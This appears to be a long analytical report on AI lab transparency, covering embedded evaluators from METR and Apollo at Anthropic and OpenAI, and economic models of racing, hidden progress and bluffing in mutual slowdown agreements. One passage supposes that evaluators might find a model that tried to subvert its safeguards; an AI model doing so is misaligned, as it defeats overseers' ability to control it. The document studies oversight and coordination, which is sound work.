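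Anthropic has already faced the question of which figure to publish. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

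A factor of 1.97 is less than two, so the public sentence was accurate on that indicator. But readers could reasonably have taken "not yet" to mean that Anthropic was further from two than it was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

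A doubling in the speed of AI progress matters under Anthropic's scaling policy, so the company had a motive to report a speedup of less than two. The episode does not show that this motive affected the wording. Anthropic gave METR the private version and let it publish its conclusion that the public version was an understatement. Amodei also wrote in September, before METR had finished, that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, which a company trying to appear slow would be unlikely to announce. The private drafts, and any comments on why the central estimate was left out, would be better evidence of intent.

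Even with METR's numbers, a company could truthfully say either that its progress had nearly doubled or that AI had not doubled it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If total progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI supplied 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

### What embedded evaluators would see

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's employee-like access on 15 October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that the six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. This access is separate from the 11-week study of acceleration,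 which began in August.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access during development, because some of the worst risks arise long before a company releases a model. Evaluators with this access are much more likely to find a hidden model than those who can test only products. It would also help them check whether a company had really slowed down, since they could look at training runs and how staff were using new models.

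However, Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six-person team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and that something will go unreviewed. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners at large banks, but those teams are bigger and have decades of established practice to draw on. A developer determined to hide a project would also know where the evaluators were looking.

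OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which receive the access each assessment needs. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise of employee-like access (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). In a later post, he added that both companies had weakened the idea, partly to protect their intellectual property.

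The evaluators report mainly to the public, on terms that differ between companies. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications from the embedded work. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can tell readers what kind of material was removed and whether it agrees with the removal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, although Anthropic did not remove anything.

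Apollo will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask it to cut confidential evidence, but may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the public may learn less from its work.

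Rivals would learn from these reports roughly what everyone else does. From METR's study of acceleration, they learned that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that METR saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck in the next 12 months. They did not learn how Anthropic was doing it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster.

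A rival deciding whether to slow down needs METR's conclusion more than its method, so these redactions need not make a mutual pledge unworkable. The rival does have to trust METR's judgement, and METR admits that the public must do so more than it considers ideal. METR took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which makes it somewhat easier to trust. The uncertainty in its estimate would be harder to overcome. METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3 times, so labs that had agreed to slow down once a rival's rate of progress doubled could still disagree about whether it had.

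OpenAI's assessments would be less useful for such a promise because they concentrate on alignment and monitoring. They might show that a model had tried to subvert its safeguards, but a rival that had agreed to slow down if OpenAI did would learn little from them about whether OpenAI had actually slowed down.

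## Two formal models of hidden progress under a mutual slowdown

A company that joins a mutual slowdown has to worry that a rival will keep racing in secret. The economists Fudenberg and Koh published a mathematical model of this problem, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), twelve days after Amodei's September essay. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to, and what changes if each firm can hide its latest progress for a while. In a related model they published in July, a firm that stops can never restart. Secrecy seems to reduce risk-taking in some older models of technology races, though, because rivals in those models take bigger risks the more they know about each other.

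### When two selfish firms would slow down

In the September model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop its technology, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research advances separately at a constant speed *g*, which is slower than full speed. If *g* is 0.5, a firm at full speed advances twice as fast as safety research.

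The danger depends on the more capable firm's level of capability. There is no risk while that level is at or below the one safety research has reached. Above it, a disaster may happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. The *hazard*, or chance of disaster per unit of time, may grow as capability pulls further ahead of safety. During a pause, existing capability stays risky until safety research catches up.

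A firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms gain if they advance together. They discount future profit at rate *r*, and development costs them nothing.

If both firms start level with safety research, they can develop at speed *g* forever and never face any risk. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing. Its value to each firm, as a multiple of current profit, is

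*P*(0) = 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

The alternative is for both to race at full speed forever and accept the danger. A pattern of behaviour is an *equilibrium* if neither firm could do better by changing only its own part in it. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is an equilibrium when the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and that racing is one when the hazard is at most (1 − *g*)*α*. (If the hazard grows with the gap, they convert it into an equivalent constant figure first.)

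The lower limit exists because the leader's capability determines the risk, so a firm that races alone faces the same danger as if both raced. It also earns at least as much as it would in a joint race. If joint racing is worth more than pacing, each firm will therefore race whatever the other does. Above the upper limit, the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

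Between the limits, both patterns are equilibria. Both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The leader races too, because racing immediately is worth 0.3448 to it, slightly more than the 0.3396 it would get by slowing down until the rival catches up.

### How long progress can stay hidden

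So far each firm sees everything the other does. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm keeps each new model internal for a lag *L* before releasing it. The rival learns of the model only at release, which is also when the model starts to earn money and create risk.

A firm can now break an agreement to pace and race for *L* units of time before its rival sees any sign of it, gaining a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). The rival can then race too, but with both firms at full speed it never closes the gap. A threat sustains the agreement. Each firm paces as long as everything it sees is consistent with the other pacing, and races forever once it sees anything else.

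Let *B*(*L*) be the value of breaking the agreement. If the hazard above the safety level is a constant *λ*, Fudenberg and Koh's formula simplifies to

*B*(*L*) = (1 − exp(−*uL*)) / *u* + exp(−*uL*) / *v*,

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, *u* = *r* − *α* + *βg* + *λ*, and *v* = *r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*. The formula is a weighted average. Racing would be worth 1/*u* if the rival kept pacing forever, and only 1/*v* if the rival responded at once. A longer lag puts more weight on 1/*u*, which is the larger of the two.

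With a constant hazard, the paper's Proposition 4 comes to this:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), pacing fails however short the lag.
- If the hazard is between the two limits, pacing can survive only if the lag is no longer than *L\**, the lag at which *B*(*L\**) = *P*(0).
- If the hazard is at or above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can survive any lag.

Racing by both firms is also an equilibrium at every lag, so prompt disclosure makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it.

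An illustrative calculation shows how the pieces fit. Let *r* = 0.08, *α* = 0.10, *β* = 0.06 and *g* = 0.5, with a constant hazard of 0.03. Pacing is then worth 1/0.06, or 16.67 times current profit. Racing is worth 25 if the rival never responds and 14.29 if it responds at once, so

*B*(*L*) = 25 − 10.71 exp(−0.04*L*).

This reaches 16.67 at a lag of about 6.3 time units. With a shorter lag, neither firm gains by cheating. At that lag, a firm that cheated would be about 3.1 units of capability ahead when its rival first noticed, and the lead would raise its profit by about 21 percent for as long as both firms survived.

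The result is sensitive to the hazard:

| Hazard | Value of racing if the rival responds at once | Value of racing if the rival never responds | Value of pacing | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 16.67 | 33.33 | 16.67 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 15.38 | 28.57 | 16.67 | 2.9 |
| 0.03 | 14.29 | 25.00 | 16.67 | 6.3 |
| 0.04 | 12.50 | 20.00 | 16.67 | 16.2 |
| 0.05 | 11.11 | 16.67 | 16.67 | No limit |

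A lower hazard makes secret racing more tempting. It raises the value of racing but not of pacing, because firms that pace never face the hazard. A firm that cheats benefits both while its rival is unaware and afterwards, when both race. The rival's retaliation deters cheating only because joint racing is dangerous. At a hazard of 0.02, joint racing is worth exactly as much as pacing, so retaliation is no punishment.

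Reassuring news about AI risk could therefore break an agreement. A lab that wanted to escape a slowdown would benefit if its rivals came to think the technology safer than it is. In the model, however, both firms know the hazard and cannot mislead each other about it. Faster safety research makes an agreement easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the hazard stays at 0.03, the longest tolerable lag grows from 6.3 to about 14.2, because firms can move faster without risk and a cheater builds a smaller lead.

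The time unit in these figures is arbitrary. If the rates are annual, a lag of 6.3 means more than six years. But profits and risks in AI may change much faster than a few percent a year, and if *r*, *α*, *β* and the hazard were all ten times as large, the limit would be about seven and a half months. Nobody knows the real values, so the model is better for showing the direction of each factor's effect than for setting a deadline for disclosure.

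Its treatment of release is also very simple. The lag is fixed, both firms know it, and the rival discovers a new model on the day the model starts earning money. Real labs choose when to release, so a lab could increase its secret lead by holding a model back for longer, though it would lose sales. A rival can also learn of a model before its release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators who track internal research could shorten or eliminate the lag.

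They also assume that a model is harmless until release. If serious risks arise earlier, as Apollo Research argues, a secret racer would bear some of the danger before earning anything extra, which would probably make cheating less attractive than the formula implies. The racer could also cause a disaster before anyone else knew the agreement had failed.

### When stopping is permanent

A pause is easy to reverse in the September model, and the threat of resuming keeps both firms honest. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) removes that threat by assuming that a firm cannot start again once it stops. Until then, each firm advances at a fixed speed. The danger comes from pushing the technology into new territory, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have built.

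If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race has a ceiling, the point at which a firm would choose to stop even if its rival's technology stayed where it was. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to go further.

Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival carries on, and the danger continues until the rival notices. If the average delay is long enough, nobody wants to go first, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. For the payoffs of the September model with a constant hazard *λ* greater than *α*, the critical average delay is

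(*λ* − *α* + *β*) / (*rα*).

With the paper's example values (*r* = 0.1, *λ* = 1, *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.25), that delay is 15 time units, which is extremely long given that a race at that hazard would end in disaster after one time unit on average. If each firm is certain that the other is rational, they can cooperate with very poor information. With shorter delays, each firm still wants the other to stop first, but holding out brings a small reward and a large danger to both, so neither holds out for long.

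More danger encourages restraint here too, but only because stopping ends the risk. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that stays dangerous after everyone has stopped developing it. A firm then stops only if its profit growth rate is no higher than the rate at which the hazard is rising, divided by (*r* + *λ*). Suppose profit would grow at 0.2, the hazard is rising at 0.05 and *r* is 0.1. If the hazard *λ* is already 0.1, the threshold is 0.25 and the firm stops. If *λ* is already 0.4, the threshold is only 0.1 and the firm continues, because it has less expected future profit to lose. In the September model, persistent danger doesn't have this effect, because safety research eventually catches up if a firm waits.

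### Trust, and why faster detection can backfire

Fudenberg and Koh next let each firm doubt whether its rival would ever stop. With some probability the rival is what they call a "crazy" type, which races on whatever happens. In practice this could be a lab whose leaders sincerely believe that the technology is safe. They measure trust by the odds that a rival is rational, and find three zones:

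- **Low trust.** Neither firm ever stops, in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- **Medium trust.** Two rational firms may both stop immediately, but they may also race forever. Both are equilibria.
- **High trust.** A firm is willing to stop first. The chance that two rational firms race forever is at most the square of (threshold odds ÷ actual odds), where the threshold is the lowest odds at which stopping first pays.

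Changing the speed of detection moves the boundaries between these zones in opposite directions, depending on whether the firms stop together on an agreed date or one stops first and waits for the other to follow.

Stopping together fails if each firm prefers to continue until it has seen the other stop. Slow detection discourages this, since a firm that waits for proof may have to race through a long and dangerous period before the proof arrives. Fast detection makes waiting less risky, but it also makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival soon notices and follows.

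The paper's example puts numbers on this. Measured in multiples of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever 1.18, and stopping when the rival never does 0.74. Stopping in vain therefore costs 0.44 more than racing. Let the odds that the rival is rational be 0.09, which is a probability of about 8 percent. A firm will stop only if the expected benefit, weighted by those odds, is at least 0.44:

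| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | Weighted benefit of stopping together instead of waiting for proof | Weighted benefit of stopping first instead of racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.09 | Firms may stop together, or race forever |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.32 | Both race forever |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.46 | A firm will stop first |

The firms can no longer stop together once the average detection delay falls below about 2.3, and they become willing to stop first only when it falls below about 0.56. If better monitoring reduced the delay to a value between those two figures, disaster would be certain, although the firms had a chance of avoiding it under the slower system.

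Fast detection restores safety only in a weak sense. With a delay of 0.5 and these odds, the upper bound on the chance that two rational firms race forever is about 90 percent. Even instant detection lowers that bound only to about 30 percent. The true chance could be much lower than these bounds, but faster detection alone doesn't solve the problem when trust is this poor.

For a mutual slowdown, the backfiring depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can restart. A lab that pauses training and later finds that its rival did not can resume after losing some weeks. It therefore has less reason to insist on proof before it pauses, and its rival knows that cheating may restart the race. Fudenberg and Koh note that threats to resume could support an early stop but also sustain a race beyond the ceiling. The warning applies better to steps that are hard to undo, such as breaking up a research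 team or giving away a lead.

### What rivals know about each other's position

An earlier group of models includes no agreement. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and some maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety always wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. *Enmity* measures how much a team minds losing. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

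The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

| Setting | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *μ* = 4, enmity 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| *μ* = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the safest case is the one in which teams don't know even their own capability. A team in that position cannot tell whether cutting corners would win the race, so it has less reason to take the risk. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Leading labs now have a much better idea of what they can do, so returning to complete ignorance is not realistic.

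The more useful comparison is between the last two columns. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, and a risky team wins only if the others are weak too. When teams know each other's capability, the leader takes risks whenever someone is close behind. If capability varies widely, two teams are more likely to be close together than to both be weak, so knowing rivals' capability does more harm. The last row is an exception, because open information is safer than private when cutting corners matters more than skill and the teams are less hostile.

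The highest score always wins in this model, so a tiny lead is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed that assumption. Two states choose between safety and speed much as before, but the state with the better performance only has a better chance of winning. If it leads by *k*, its chance is

1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*)).

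The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0, each side is equally likely to win, and as *m* grows very large, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when both states' capabilities are public, the states compete less if the gap between them is wide, because the one behind has little hope of winning. If the gap is narrow, they cut corners on safety to get ahead. In a simulation with high enmity, public information was more dangerous than private information when *m* was above about 6, and safer when *m* was lower. If luck plays a large part, sacrificing safety improves a state's chances only slightly, so two closely matched rivals are less tempted to do it.

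They use the Space Race to illustrate the danger of a narrow, visible gap. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority, and hurried only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. They contrast this with South Africa, which built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without setting off a race. The contrast is suggestive but not very strong, because South Africa's neighbours would have had little capacity to race even if they had known, whereas the United States launched its own satellite four months after Sputnik.

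Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as scientists learn what works, as happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American government was spending heavily and accepting more risk. If AI follows the same path, publishing how close the labs are to each other will become more dangerous as they approach AGI. Emery-Xu and colleagues say hype can have a similar effect if it persuades rivals that progress is rapid and certain when it is not.

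### Why the models disagree about transparency

The models give different answers mainly because they give firms different things to do with what they learn.

| Model | What a firm may not know | How it can use the information | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Its rival's latest progress | Race if the rival has cheated | Makes restraint easier |
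| *Racing to Ruin* | Whether its rival has stopped, or ever would | Stop for good | Can destroy early stopping, then bring some of it back |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Its rival's capability | Choose a level of safety once | Reduces risk unless small leads are decisive |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Its rival's capability, and perhaps its own | Choose a level of safety once | Usually increases risk |

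In the two older models, each firm makes a single choice and then the race ends. Firms make no promises and have no later chance to punish cheating, so they can use information about a rival only to judge how tough the competition is. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firms choose repeatedly, and each can use information to check whether the other has kept its word. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves note that information may play a different role where agreements are possible.

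The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 lasted weeks and were reversible, and the main parties to any agreement would be a few labs that know each other well. These conditions are closest to those in the September model, which favours transparency. But the labs have not yet agreed on shared limits, and until they do, the older models are a reason for caution about transparency. News that a rival is only weeks behind could push a leader to cut corners.

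Information about a lab's speed can be partly separated from information about its position. An outside assessor could confirm whether a lab has kept to an agreed pace without publishing who is ahead. But a rival that knows the lab's past position and speed can estimate where the lab is now.

### Hidden progress is not the same as a false claim

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm may learn of a rival's progress late, but what it learns is always true. If a firm hears nothing, its rival may still be racing, or may have stopped without the news having arrived yet. No firm can announce a model it doesn't have or fake a stop, so the models cover concealing proximity to AGI but not feigning it.

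The two models also give a firm no reason to feign being close to AGI. In the September model, under the strategy that sustains pacing, a firm that seemed to have jumped ahead would provoke its rival to race. Neither paper includes a promise to halt, or to help a rival, when that rival gets close to AGI.

The older models leave out deception too. Each scenario fixes what the teams know, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure and spying to future research. Models of commercial races, in which firms choose what to announce, are closer to the question. But the older models' formulas can show how much a successful lie would be worth.

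In the version where the higher score always wins, suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If both sides know this, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the follower 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader tricks the follower into believing the gap is 0.5, the follower gives up hope of winning and raises its safety to 0.5. The leader can then raise its own to almost 0.7 and still win, which cuts the chance of disaster to about 30 percent. If the follower instead tricked the leader into believing the gap was 0.5, the leader would choose complete safety, and the follower could overtake it with a safety level of almost 0.8.

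The leader can therefore gain by feigning a larger lead, and the follower by concealing how close it is. In this example, either lie also makes the race safer, because it persuades the other side to relax. This holds only if the deceived side believes the lie until its choice is final. In a longer race, it could discover the lie and speed up, and it would then have good reason to doubt the next report, even a true one.

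## Early product announcements and hidden breakthroughs in commercial races

In ordinary technology markets, some companies announce products long before release, partly to discourage competitors. Others hide a breakthrough so that competitors keep working on the wrong thing. Economists have studied both behaviours, and their findings help explain when an AI lab would gain by feigning or concealing proximity to AGI.

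### Software announced long before release

*Vaporware* is software that a company announces well before it can deliver it, if it ever does. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) reports their findings that 60 percent of the products came out at least six months after the announcement, 22 percent came out at least twelve months after it, and about 47 percent were more than three months late. These figures probably leave out the most extreme bluffs, products that were announced but never released, because they have no release date.

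A long delay between a product's announcement and its release does not show that the company was dishonest. It may have announced early so that customers could plan, and software projects often overrun. An early announcement is deliberate deception only if the company never expected to meet its date.

Bayus and colleagues modelled why a company might deliberately announce a product too early. An early release date suggests that the company can develop the product cheaply, which may persuade a rival to stay out of the market. In the model, antitrust authorities penalise missed dates, which presumably makes the signal credible because a company with high costs would miss an early date by more. If so, efficient developers gain more from an early date than companies with nothing to sell.

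The evidence about named companies is mostly accusation. Gill quotes marketing researchers who wrote that competitors considered Microsoft's early announcements unfair because the company sometimes announced software it had not yet developed. Experts saw Netscape's early announcement of electronic publishing software as an attempt to keep Microsoft out of that market. Showing that either company was bluffing would require comparing the release date it announced with the date its engineers expected.

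An early product announcement can slow the adoption of a competing product, whatever the motive behind it. Dranove and Gandal (2000), in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, found that the announcement of DIVX, a format incompatible with DVD, slowed the adoption of DVDs. This happened before DIVX's backers had sold anything, and they may have believed in their plans.

Investors also penalize firms for missed promises. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that missed deadlines for introducing products, and found that announcing the delay reduced a firm's market value by an average of 5.25 percent. This loss is one component of the penalty *K* in the earlier bluffing formula, and it is not large for a bluff that could remove a major competitor.

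A company that expects to make more announcements has a further reason to be honest. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) models product announcements as cheap talk that can still convey some information about quality, because the company has a reputation to protect. An AI lab may care less about its reputation as AGI approaches. If its leaders think that the first company to build AGI will win a lasting advantage, they may not expect to need anyone's trust in the next race.

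### Showing a rival a real result

Gill (2008) asks why a firm would reveal a true result to a competitor that could use it. In his model, two firms are each working towards a two-stage innovation. The leader has finished the first stage and must decide whether to pay for the second. It can also publish its first-stage result, which the follower will see before making the same decision.

When the leader publishes, the follower can infer that the leader intends to continue, because a leader about to quit would not go to even the small trouble of publishing. A follower that does not want to compete with a committed leader may then drop out. But publishing also gives the follower some of the leader's knowledge, which may lead it to stay in.

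Gill assumes that the leader can publish only results that others can verify, so the follower believes what the leader publishes. Because the leader cannot exaggerate, the model explains why it would disclose real progress but not why it would feign progress. Gill suggests Boeing's 7E7 Dreamliner as a possible example of such disclosure. Boeing announced in January 2003 that it had given the planned aircraft a development designation, which it said "signals the company's commitment" to building it. Over the following months, Boeing released technical details such as the choice of composite materials.

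An illustrative calculation shows which results a leader would publish. Each firm's first-stage result is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and its final innovation is worth somewhere between that number and 1. Let the second stage cost 0.5. If both firms finish, competition leaves each with 80 percent of the value of its innovation. A follower with a weaker result can close half the gap after seeing the leader's. Gill's formulas then give:

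| Leader's first-stage result | What the leader does |
|---|---|
| Below 0.18 | Quits and publishes nothing |
| 0.18 to 0.31 | Continues and publishes |
| Above 0.31 | Continues in secret |

A follower that sees no publication cannot tell whether the leader has failed or done very well. It estimates an about 80 percent chance that the leader is continuing, and stays in the race if its own result is at least 0.19. After a publication, it is certain that it has a competitor and stays only if its result is at least 0.25. Publishing can therefore drive out followers with results between 0.19 and 0.25. A leader with a very good result prefers secrecy because sharing its knowledge would keep more followers in the race than the announcement would drive out. If followers could close only a tenth of their gap with the leader, the leader would publish every result above 0.18.

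An AI lab's silence is just as ambiguous. The example also suggests that a lab will be more willing to demonstrate a capability if the demonstration does not reveal how to reproduce it.

The leader has no motive to publish if the second stage is cheap enough that both firms will continue whatever they learn, because publishing would not deter the follower. It also has no motive if competition is strong and the cost is moderate, because the follower then assumes that the leader is continuing even when it publishes nothing, and a publication would only help the follower. If the cost is high, the leader may publish whenever it continues, because the news always discourages the follower.

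The case with strong competition and moderate costs probably best fits the leading AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly intend to keep developing more capable models, so neither has to publish an interim result to prove it. Gill's mechanism is more relevant to a lab whose commitment is in doubt, such as a new entrant or a company that has fallen behind.

News of a breakthrough can make a rival work less hard or harder, depending on the rival's own progress. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each can prove that it has made the first without giving away any technology. Kocourek compares this to SpaceX's rocket launches, which show what the rockets can do but not how SpaceX built them. After hearing the news, a rival that has made no breakthrough works less hard because it now has less chance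 of winning, while a rival that has also made one works harder because it learns that the race is close.

In this model, a firm never reveals its breakthrough after its rival has revealed one. If neither has revealed a breakthrough, a firm that has one reveals it immediately only when research is difficult, because its rival will then probably stay behind for a long time. When research is easy, both firms keep quiet because each expects the other to catch up soon. At intermediate difficulty, each firm would prefer the other to reveal first.

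By this reasoning, labs only a few months apart, as Amodei says the leading American ones usually are, have little to gain from telling each other about a breakthrough. A lab with a lead of several years would have more reason to tell its rivals. Kocourek also assumes that a firm cannot credibly show that it has *not* made a breakthrough. Outsiders face the same difficulty when they try to rule out that a lab has hidden models.

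### Hiding a faster method

A firm may want to hide a breakthrough because knowing about it would help its rival make better decisions. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms racing to develop a product, such as a vaccine, for a fixed prize that goes to the first to finish. At every moment, each firm divides its effort between developing the product by a slow, known method and researching a faster one. Neither firm can see how the other divides its effort or whether the other has found the faster method.

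Suppose that, on average, the slow method takes five years, and the faster method takes two and a half years to find and another year to use. A firm with no information about its rival should look for the faster method, since three and a half years is less than five. But suppose Firm A has already found it. Firm B is now unlikely to find the method and finish the product before A does, so its best option is the slow method. In the model, the chance of success does not depend on how long a firm has already been working. B therefore has about a 17 percent chance of winning if it switches to the slow method and about 14 percent if it keeps looking for the faster one, so A gains if B does not know that it should switch.

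A can instead patent the method and license it to B. Both firms can then use it, the product arrives sooner, and A can charge the highest fee B will pay. But B learns from the patent application that A has the method. B then knows it should use the slow method if it refuses the licence, which limits the fee A can charge.

Secrecy is also risky, because B could later find the method and patent it, and A could then lose the right to use its own discovery. Some legal systems have a *prior-use defence*, which protects a firm that was using a method before someone else patented it. Kim and Poggi find that firms keep their discoveries secret when the prize is large and this protection is strong, but that a large prize alone is not enough.

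Their formulas give the following values to A in the example, measured in years of running costs. B is still looking for the method and would patent it on finding it:

| Prize | Patent and license | Hide, with full prior-use protection | Hide, with no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.5 | 16.3 | 14.3 |
| 29 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 21.1 |
| 40 | 33.2 | 33.4 | 29.5 |

With full protection, A prefers to hide the method once the prize exceeds 29. The benefit of misleading B grows with the prize, but the part of the licence fee that reflects the running costs the firms save by finishing sooner does not. With no protection, A is better off licensing at any of these prizes.

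At a prize of 40, hiding is worth less than 1 percent more to A than licensing, but it has a larger effect on the race. The product takes 1.75 years on average if both firms share what they find, and about 2.1 years if both always hide it. Kim and Poggi count the delay as a loss to society. People who think AI is advancing too fast might welcome the delay, but they would also have less warning of how close the labs were.

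The prize for building AGI could be enormous, so the model's first condition for concealment seems likely to hold. The second condition is harder to judge because it concerns patents, and a lab may be able to keep a training method secret without much fear that a rival will patent it. Labs competing to build the best AI system are also unlikely to license their best training methods to each other, and a lab that cannot collect a licence fee has even less reason to disclose than a firm in the model.

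Kim and Poggi's result differs from Kocourek's finding that a leader sometimes wants its rival to know about a breakthrough, because the rival has more options in Kim and Poggi's model. In Kocourek's model, the rival can only change how hard it works, so the bad news may make it slow down. In Kim and Poggi's, it can also change its method, so the same news helps it compete. An AI lab deciding whether to reveal a breakthrough would therefore have to predict whether its rivals would slow down or redirect their research.

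### When secrecy makes firms disclose sooner

A firm that hides its progress may worry that its rival is hiding progress too. *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) models a race in which firms make breakthroughs privately and can then keep improving them. The first firm to patent its innovation ends the race. A firm that waits can get a more valuable patent but risks losing everything to a competitor, so it may patent earlier than is best for society.

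Hopenhayn and Squintani applied a more detailed version of the model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s. They estimated that the best research period for society would have been 43 percent longer than the actual one, and that the innovations firms patented had only 62 percent of their potential value. These estimates depend on unobserved quantities, such as how fast an unpatented seed gained value. They set those quantities so that the model approximated the industry's actual research times and returns.

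*Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) found, in a related group of models, that secrecy can still make firms wait longer than they would if everyone's progress were public. The two results are compatible, because a race can last longer than it would with open information and still end too soon for society.

AI labs may have reasons to conceal breakthroughs, but competition can also push them to reveal progress earlier than they would like. A lab that fears a rival is about to release a similar model may release its own before it is ready. The pressure is strongest when the first to announce wins something exclusive, such as a patent. Being first to release an AI model usually brings no such prize, because competitors can still sell theirs. But OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause could create one if rivals trusted it, since OpenAI would presumably put its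 resources behind only one project. Two careful labs that were both close to AGI would then each have reason to come forward before the other.

### What a pledge adds

In an ordinary market, a competitor leaves a race when it no longer expects to make enough money by staying. An announcement can drive a competitor out only by changing that expectation, which it often cannot do. In the example based on Gill's model, publishing drives out only followers whose results lie between 0.19 and 0.25, or about 6 percent of all possible followers, while stronger ones stay in the race.

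Under a rival-conditioned pledge, the competitor may stop even though it could profitably continue, so the pledge could remove a strong competitor that no product announcement would have discouraged. This makes a successful bluff more valuable and also gives a lab that really is close to AGI more reason to prove it.

A small extra reward could change a lab's decision. In the example based on Kim and Poggi's model, with a prize of 40 and full protection, A prefers hiding its method to licensing it by only about 0.3 years of running costs. If B had promised to pause on learning that A had the method, and the pause was worth more to A than this difference, A would disclose. A promise by B to pause only while A is far behind would instead strengthen A's preference for hiding.

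Commercial experience is a poor guide to how easily outsiders would expose a false claim about AGI. A software company names a product and a date, so customers know when it has missed the date, even if they do not know why. A lab that says it is close to AGI may not specify a system or a date. If it gives a date, it can later argue that a system it has already released was the one it meant, or that AGI was never a single event. The lab may then avoid the fall in share price that follows a missed deadline.

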